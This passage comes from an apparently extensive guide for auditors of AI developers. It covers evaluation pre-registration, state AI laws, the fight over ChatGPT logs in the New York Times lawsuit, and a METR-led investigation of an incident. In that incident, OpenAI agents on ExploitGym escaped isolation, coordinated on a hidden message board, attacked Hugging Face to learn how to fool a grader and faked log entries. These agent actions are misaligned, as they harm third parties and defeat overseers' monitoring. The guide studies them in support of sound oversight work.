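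This makes it hard to change the rules after seeing the results, but the developer can still run the test privately first and commit to a plan it knows will succeed. It could also publish hashes of 27 plans and reveal only the one that went well. To prevent this, an outside register would have to number each plan and show which ones have no published result. Private rehearsal would also be much less useful if an outsider chose the questions after the developer had committed to a plan and a model version.

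The hash doesn't show that staff followed the plan either, so the auditor needs the logs or a rerun to check that. A rerun is the stronger check, but it can be expensive, and a model's answers vary from run to run. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result. With 100 independent questions and a true score near 50%, two properly conducted runs will differ by more than 10 points about one time in seven.

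### Reporting standards

A reporting standard makes some of these choices visible without requiring a new test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A reader gives the report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and nothing for the rest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three model reports from spring 2025 to find where more detail would help readers interpret the results. The developers wrote those reports before the checklist existed, so low marks would not show that they had ignored it.

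STREAM is useful to an auditor mainly as a list of questions to ask. It grades how well a report describes the tests it includes, so a developer could describe one chosen test perfectly and leave out 26 others. A high total could also hide a serious gap, such as the omission of the one setting that explains a test score, so auditors should read the individual grades before the total.

### What California and New York require

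California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes these duties and predicts that California's and New York's rules will largely converge.

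A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Under the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This helps an auditor who later gets access to the full document. But the clause covers only information removed from a published document, so it doesn't require the developer to keep a test log that was never in the document.

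New York nearly required test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes this provision in the version of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and substitutes a new one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a framework like California's replaced the original safety protocol, which had to set out testing procedures in detail.

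The final version does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An auditor should not cite the replication wording from December 2025 as a current duty. More detailed rules may follow, because the act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Until then, an auditor who wants enough detail to repeat a test should require that detail in the contract before the developer runs the test.

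## Getting conversation and agent logs from the company that holds them

An auditor can't rerun a chatbot's past conversations with users the way they can rerun a test, so any claim about how a deployed model behaved depends on the surviving logs. The best-documented attempt to obtain such logs is a copyright case against OpenAI. Even with a federal court's backing, the news organisations that brought the case waited about two years for the first 20 million conversations.

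### What a log contains and how long it lasts

In that court case, each log is a whole conversation, which OpenAI describes as "a complete exchange of multiple prompt-output pairs" (Brodkin, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order*). An auditor measuring how often a model gives harmful answers therefore has to choose whether to count conversations or individual answers. A conversation with ten harmful answers counts as one in the first method and ten in the second.

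The filter labels and other fields stored with the text can be hard to interpret. The News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of news organisations suing OpenAI, quote a letter in which OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. A requester may therefore also need an engineer to explain the fields.

When a model acts as an agent, the developer's inference log shows only what the model asked a tool to do. The action itself, such as sending an email or changing a file, happens on the customer's system. To match the developer's log to the customer's records, an auditor needs an identifier that appears in both and enough detail about the action. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for authorising agents lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet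 the draft's minimum and still not show who received an email.

How long a company keeps a log depends on the product. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting them or compressing them for longer storage. OpenAI's lawyers told the court in May 2026 that even material marked for deletion stays for 30 days.

| Type of use | What OpenAI is likely to hold | Where to ask |
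|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation that the user keeps | A searchable copy for about 30 days, then a compressed one | OpenAI |
| Deleted or temporary ChatGPT conversation | A copy for about 30 days, unless a court orders otherwise | OpenAI, within days |
| A business's own software calling OpenAI's models | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default | The business, then OpenAI |
| ChatGPT for large organisations | Logs that OpenAI says it does not control | The organisation |
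| Zero-retention contract | No prompts or responses after processing | The customer |

Other developers set their own terms, and any company can change its terms. A requester should save a copy of the terms that applied when the events happened.

In a US lawsuit, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a case, even if no judge is involved yet. If the parties can't agree on what to hand over, a judge can order production. An auditor can't order production and needs a contract or a statute that grants access.

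### Sixteen months before the order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles in its answers. Only ChatGPT's conversation logs could show how often this happens with ordinary users.

The News Plaintiffs say the Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 to remind it to preserve ChatGPT's output. A year later, the plaintiffs asked the court for a preservation order. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to their work. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. The order came 503 days after the Times sued, more than sixteen times OpenAI's 30-day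 deletion period.

OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. That is a good argument if deleted conversations resemble the rest. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), the judge refused to change the ruling and repeated an example from an earlier hearing. In the example, a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete every chat. If many users did this, the deleted logs would contain more evidence than the surviving ones. The judge did not find that this had happened, and invited proposals for testing whether the deleted and surviving logs differed.

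The order ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that Wang approved two weeks later. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving data from selected accounts. For privacy reasons, the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Someone who studied only the deleted logs that OpenAI preserved could say little about users there.

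### OpenAI's offer to search the sample itself

OpenAI's chronology of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, states that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025, the News Plaintiffs were asking for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal information removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the plaintiffs accepted but said they would keep asking for more.

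OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and proposed to run searches itself and produce only the conversations that matched. This would have protected far more users, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. But a requester who sees only the matches can't tell what the search missed. A search for "New York Times" would find a user asking for a Times article by name but miss an answer that reproduced three paragraphs of one without naming the paper. OpenAI could have partly met this objection by also handing over a few thousand randomly chosen conversations that did not match.

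Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. In a November objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the plaintiffs' own concession, more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's output. In an updated filing in December, OpenAI (2025) said the scale of the disclosure was incompatible with the rule that evidence requests must be proportionate.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026), he reasoned that the request had already shrunk from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, that OpenAI had removed identifying details, and that logs reproducing no articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

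In considering users' privacy, Stein relied on the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order that restricts use of the material. OpenAI says its access controls prevent the plaintiffs from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

### Up to 2,000 conversations in 20 million

OpenAI wrote that "more than 99.99%" of the 20 million conversations in the sample are irrelevant, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that may be relevant. That could still be a lot of evidence. At the same rate, 10 billion conversations would contain up to a million relevant ones.

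That last step works only if the sample was drawn at random and nobody changed it afterwards. Because the events are so rare, removing just 2,000 of the 20 million logs, or one in every 10,000, could eliminate every relevant conversation.

The News Plaintiffs allege much larger changes. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The total is uncertain as well as disputed. The motion puts it at 10% in one place and at over two million logs in another, but the two counts add up to about 1.73 million, or 8.7%, if the first is taken as exactly a million.

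Suppose the original sample of 20 million logs contained 2,000 relevant conversations, and 1.73 million of the logs then needed replacing. If the missing logs were a random selection, their replacements would contain about as many relevant conversations, and the count would hardly change. Now suppose people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were much more likely to delete their chats, so that half of the relevant conversations were among the missing logs. The remaining 18.27 million logs would contain the other 1,000, and replacements drawn at random from similar surviving logs would add about 95. The sample would be the same size, but the count would have fallen from 2,000 to about 1,095.

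This could happen even if no one chose logs to hide evidence. The auditor can detect it only if they know which entries are replacements and why the originals are missing. If the holder leaves the gaps empty, the auditor at least knows that 1.73 million results are unknown.

### Redactions and changed identifiers

OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025. The News Plaintiffs say the company had used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per log across 20 million logs. At a hearing in January, Wang used a figure of 15.4 million logs, which raises the average to more than 1,200. Wang told OpenAI it had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI had described them as "intentionally robust". It produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before fact-gathering ended.

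Heavy redaction can make a search return a misleadingly low number. Suppose 2,000 conversations mention a newspaper, and a tool that hides names blacks out the title in 1,900 of them. A search for the title will find only 100, and a requester who didn't know how the tool worked would report that as the total. The News Plaintiffs say the January version still hid some of their names and web domains.

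According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs' filings also allege that OpenAI hashed the conversations' identifiers. Hashing can help protect users, since an original identifier might lead back to a user's account. But a requester who selects conversation 4417 and receives one labelled "a91f" can't tell whether it is the same conversation or a replacement, and can't match it with a copy in another dataset. OpenAI could protect users equally well by giving each conversation one code and reusing it whenever it produced the data. A neutral third party could hold the list that links codes to original identifiers.

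### The order for 88 million more logs

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations predated a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Unlike a sample of later conversations, they could show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter.

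The larger collection can't replace the sample of 20 million, though. The News Plaintiffs say it has no record of ChatGPT fetching web pages to answer questions, which is one of the uses of their work they are suing over. They depend mainly on the smaller sample for evidence of that use.

Wang also criticised Vincent Monaco, who testified on OpenAI's behalf. In the order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), Wang found that Monaco was not properly prepared and that the company's objections and the resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Wang postponed a decision on penalties.

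### The sanctions motion of July 2026

Monaco testified again in April. On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Their motion is one side's argument, and much of the testimony it relies on is blacked out in the public version.

| What the News Plaintiffs allege | What Wang had said or ordered by then |
|---|---|
| OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and continued after the May 2025 order | Said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had obeyed the order |
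| OpenAI replaced up to 10% of the selected logs | No ruling quoted in the motion |
| OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that nobody could search it properly | Called the data "unusable" at a hearing |
| OpenAI hid tools that could search its logs and training data | Found its witness unprepared and the questioning obstructed, but did not find that it had hidden tools |

The accusation about hidden tools is the most serious for anyone who relies on a developer to describe its own systems. In May 2025, Monaco stated in writing that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large dataset of output logs for specific content. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI already had one. Staff on an internal project called Giraffe studied how often ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted text, and by June 2023 they had assembled the 78 million conversations and removed personal details from them.

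OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and part of an effort to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its August court response, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history". The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence about the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

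OpenAI gave more specific answers in earlier filings, which are quoted in the motion. It said the 78 million conversations were not a new source, because they came from the same body of data as the sample. It also said Giraffe's analysis addressed a different question from the plaintiffs'. Part of the dispute may be about what "search" means. A tool that scans a fixed collection of cleaned conversations might not work on tens of billions of compressed logs. But 78 million conversations is a large dataset by ordinary standards, and the written statement said OpenAI could not search one. An auditor can avoid this argument by asking what searches the company has already run, on which data and with which tools, as well as what searches it can run.

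OpenAI's chronology, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion. It also omits the March order, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that the judge had not ruled. Anyone citing the case should check the court's docket first.

### What a court may infer from lost logs

Under Rule 37 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may penalize a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence by barring it from using certain evidence or by treating a disputed fact as proved.

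A separate part of the rule applies when an electronic record is lost because a party that should have kept it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the record cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell a jury to do so, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. In New York's federal courts, the requester must show that this intent was more likely than not.

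A court therefore can't automatically assume that routinely deleted logs would have hurt the company that deleted them. The News Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's statements about its tools, made while it continued to delete logs, show intent. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat it as established that the logs show substantial reproduction of their work, and to let the jury hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. If the court only barred OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, OpenAI could not use a low rate of reproduction in that sample as a defence.

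An auditor has no equivalent of Rule 37 and, under Zhao's decision rule, would have to call a claim undecidable if the missing logs could change the answer. In a contract, the developer can agree to a stricter rule that counts each missing log as a violation. If an auditor requests 1,000 logs, receives 990 and finds 3 violations, the true rate is between 0.3% and 1.3%. Under the stricter rule, the auditor reports 1.3% and explains why. The developer then has a reason to keep its logs and gains nothing by losing a damaging one.

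### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats

A second dispute concerned chats that were already before a court. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to keep the attacker's ChatGPT logs secret. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the logs to be released on 8 December.

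OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, an ongoing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley rejected the "vague reference" to the province's privacy law. The requests had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. Corley did not rule that the act never covers chatbots, so another company could still invoke it with a better argument.

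Judge Corley allowed some redaction. Conversations with advice on making explosives or other weapons stay out of the release while the two sides propose a way to file them under seal. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who had said she was a minor were central to the case. An auditor can test a redaction by checking whether it removes evidence needed to answer the question in dispute, as hiding those replies would have done and hiding bomb instructions may not.

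### What the EU's logging rules will require

The EU's AI Act will require some logs even when there is no court case. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period.

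The EU has postponed these duties. Zhao reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not fall under these articles merely because millions of people use it.

Even then, the articles leave the company much discretion. For most high-risk uses, they don't require the log to contain the full text of prompts and answers. They also don't require anyone outside the company to write a second record. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Six months is also short compared with the periods covered by the disputes described here. The sample the News Plaintiffs first requested covered two years of conversations, from December 2022 to November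 2024.

### How to ask for logs

Both court cases suggest a procedure that an auditor can write into a contract before any dispute begins.

1. Send a preservation demand on the first day. It should name the products, the dates and the fields, and cover deleted and temporary chats, because a delay of 31 days may be too long. It should ask for every account linked to a person or organisation. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account in June 2025, and she opened another, so a request for one account would have missed part of the record. The contract should also bind any company that later buys the developer or its data.

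2. Select the logs at random, without letting the holder choose. The holder first supplies a numbered list of every conversation in scope, including those awaiting deletion, and fixes the list by publishing its hash. Only then does the requester draw the numbers. If a selected log is missing, the holder marks the gap and gives the reason. Any replacement comes from a reserve list that the requester drew at the same time.

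3. Keep identifiers stable. Each conversation should have the same code in every file the holder produces. For agents, that code should also link the inference log to the customer's record of what the agent did.

4. Agree on redaction before anyone runs the tool. A label such as "[patient name]" is more useful than a black bar, because it shows what kind of information is missing. The two sides should list the words that the tool must leave visible, try it on 1,000 logs and count how many known matches a search still finds. The holder keeps the originals so that a neutral reviewer can check some of the redactions.

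5. Require a record of deletions. For each one, it should give the date, the number of logs, the product, the reason, and the person or automatic rule responsible. The requester can compare these numbers with the total for each month. A month in which a third of the conversations disappeared then needs an explanation, even if nobody can recover their contents.

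## Investigating an incident from records the company supplies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. METR published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. Almost all the evidence came from OpenAI, and the researchers carefully documented how they obtained it, what was missing and how they tested it.

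### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. On 29 July they agreed terms with OpenAI for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, so they spent six days on its premises in all.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated anyone's systems, and whether OpenAI was investigating itself properly.

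These limits excluded some of the most important events. OpenAI discloses that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The alert fell within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions covers how staff responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, drawn from OpenAI's own report.

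METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access was sensible after the model had hacked another company, but it prevented experiments such as giving the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

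OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR would have told them if it had thought otherwise.

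### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | An outline, based on a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A detailed account of 7–13 July |

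OpenAI's staff had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. As in the copyright case, the matches alone couldn't show how many relevant transcripts the search had missed.

The investigators tested the selection of transcripts on their second visit. They drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writer of only three of these among the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

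On 3 August, before that visit, the investigators had proposed a much wider search, but had also offered to publish with the existing data if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because a wider search would take too long. After the 30% result, it changed course and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The right to publish the gaps probably helped the investigators get these transcripts, since without them OpenAI would have been releasing an outside report based on less than a third of the activity.

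The agents had built their message board inside Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's copy of the storage area that held the board contained about 20 million entries. The investigators worked directly on the 1.2 million that began with the letters the agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. The investigators checked the remaining 18.8 million only by sampling them with an OpenAI researcher, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

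OpenAI made this copy on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. METR thinks this probably didn't affect the data much, because the agents had little reason to do it and every attempt it saw had failed. But it had no transcripts from that day, so it couldn't be sure.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Without timestamps, an investigator can't tell which of two agents had an idea first, or whether an agent acted before or after another posted an instruction.

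The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, they would date step 220 to 14:10. This method is inaccurate when one step takes much longer than the rest. If a single command at step 205 ran for 25 of those 30 minutes, the true time of step 220 would be about 14:27.

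To measure the error, the team hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one. The investigators then picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. The ten times that agents had seen on a clock were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This accuracy is enough to order the main events of a six-day period, but not to establish who acted first in a quick exchange.

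### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test of the transcripts. They drew another 100 messages from the board and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a restart wiped part of it. It couldn't find which agent wrote the remaining message.

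METR concludes from this that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that their transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. The second figure can be lower because transcripts can be incomplete. If every agent were in the dataset but each transcript stopped halfway, the first figure would be 100% and the second about 50%. With only 100 messages, the true figures could be as low as about 95% and 86%.

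The check starts from messages on the board, so it can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there, or a message that disappeared before OpenAI made its copy. It also can't detect anything missing from both of OpenAI's datasets.

Hugging Face kept its own records of the attack. Fortune (2026) describes Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company's analysis covered roughly 17,600 automated actions. An investigator could look for each of those actions in OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem, so Hugging Face's original server logs would be better evidence than the published account.

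Hugging Face's records had already helped identify the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, OpenAI had seen nothing to connect its alerts with the attack Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

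### What rested on OpenAI's word

Some facts reached the investigators only as company statements.

| What OpenAI stated | What the investigators could check |
|---|---|
| It had not redacted the transcripts | They noticed no sign of redaction |
| The main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory | This fitted what they saw, but they did not investigate it carefully |
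| The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release | They could not run the model |
| A model first gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June | Out of scope |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts agreed |

The last statement has much better support than the others because Hugging Face recorded the same event. The first statement is the most important because nearly every finding depends on the transcripts. A skilful deletion might leave no visible sign, and the investigators didn't have the original files to compare the transcripts with.

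### Using the developer's model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them, even at one million tokens each. The investigators had six days on the premises, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

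The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could absorb. The investigators ran twelve searches for kinds of behaviour across the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to use much of the analysis from three of them.

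Bias is harder to correct. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

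The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They would probably have had more trouble with a model that was deliberately protecting other copies of itself. They could partly address this by repeating the most important searches with another developer's model. If the company won't send its transcripts to a competitor, the investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on the company's own machines. They could also hide 50 known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the analysis agents report.

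### Where the two reports disagree

The investigators discovered the agents' faked entries only after OpenAI supplied the larger dataset. They found them in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one case the team already knew about.

OpenAI also describes attempts at tampering, but writes that none it observed affected the logs "our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as evidence. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, in which case an investigator would want that log too. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it had no chance to ask about the discrepancy.

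The reports also differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the exercises. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the motive METR describes.

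OpenAI's report omits some basic evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it contains neither the prompt OpenAI gave the agents nor any code. It also lacks the examples of agents' messages that staff had shown at a security conference. METR's report includes many such messages but only summarises the instructions, so readers can't judge whether the wording encouraged the attack.

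### Was it an independent investigation?

Critics said that no inquiry on these terms could be independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could refuse any question, supplied the evidence and could redact the result. Such an inquiry can be accurate and still miss whatever would embarrass the company most. The investigators also need the company's goodwill if they want to be invited back. Some critics want a public body that could demand evidence and control its own report, as an air-accident investigator can.

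METR concedes part of this. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced what they wrote and redacted. They still stand by their conclusions, and METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". The investigators argue that bringing in outsiders early, while the company is still investigating, is valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the team in some depth, and the company handed over more than a thousand transcripts.

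The record supports METR on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The data grew more than fourfold because the investigators showed that it was incomplete, and their findings contradict OpenAI's on at least one important point. The critics are right about the rest, because no outsider has established why staff let the June run continue or how training produced a model that behaved this way, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

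Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly verify.

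### What METR wants from future investigations

METR published its own proposals on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

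Investigators would first establish what happened, which is roughly what the August investigation did. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. This would require running every model involved and searching its training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, the developer would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

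A systematic record of incidents would depend on developers finding them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic discovered only in August that one of its models had accessed outside systems in January.

### Requests for the first day

The August investigators obtained some of the following only after weeks of negotiation, and never obtained others. An investigator should ask for all of it before reading the first transcript.

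- A sealed copy of every system the agents could have altered, with its hash and the time of copying. Staff should make it before they start repairs, and keep any earlier backups.
- A list of every agent run in the period, taken from the software that launched the runs. OpenAI's ExploitGym tests launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigator can then write the search rule, apply it to the full list and count what it leaves out.
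- The exact prompts, the harness settings and the time of each action. If the company can't supply all the times, the investigator should choose a few hundred for it to retrieve.
- The alerts that staff received before the incident, their notes, and interviews with the people who decided what to do. Researchers who study the agents afterwards may know nothing about those decisions.
- Permission to contact the victim and any other affected company, and to obtain their logs directly from them.
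- A working copy of each model involved, in a locked environment where the investigator can run experiments. The company can withdraw the model from all other use.
- A written list of the facts that the investigator must take on trust, each with the name of an employee who vouches for it.
- The right to follow evidence beyond the agreed dates and questions. If the company refuses, the investigator should be free to publish the refusal, along with a description of any missing data and important redactions.

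## Making later changes to a log detectable

METR couldn't rule out that OpenAI's agents had edited their message board before OpenAI copied it. A tamper-evident log would have helped. A developer, an intruder or an agent can still change such a log, but anyone who had already stored a hash of it elsewhere can detect the change.

### A chain of three entries

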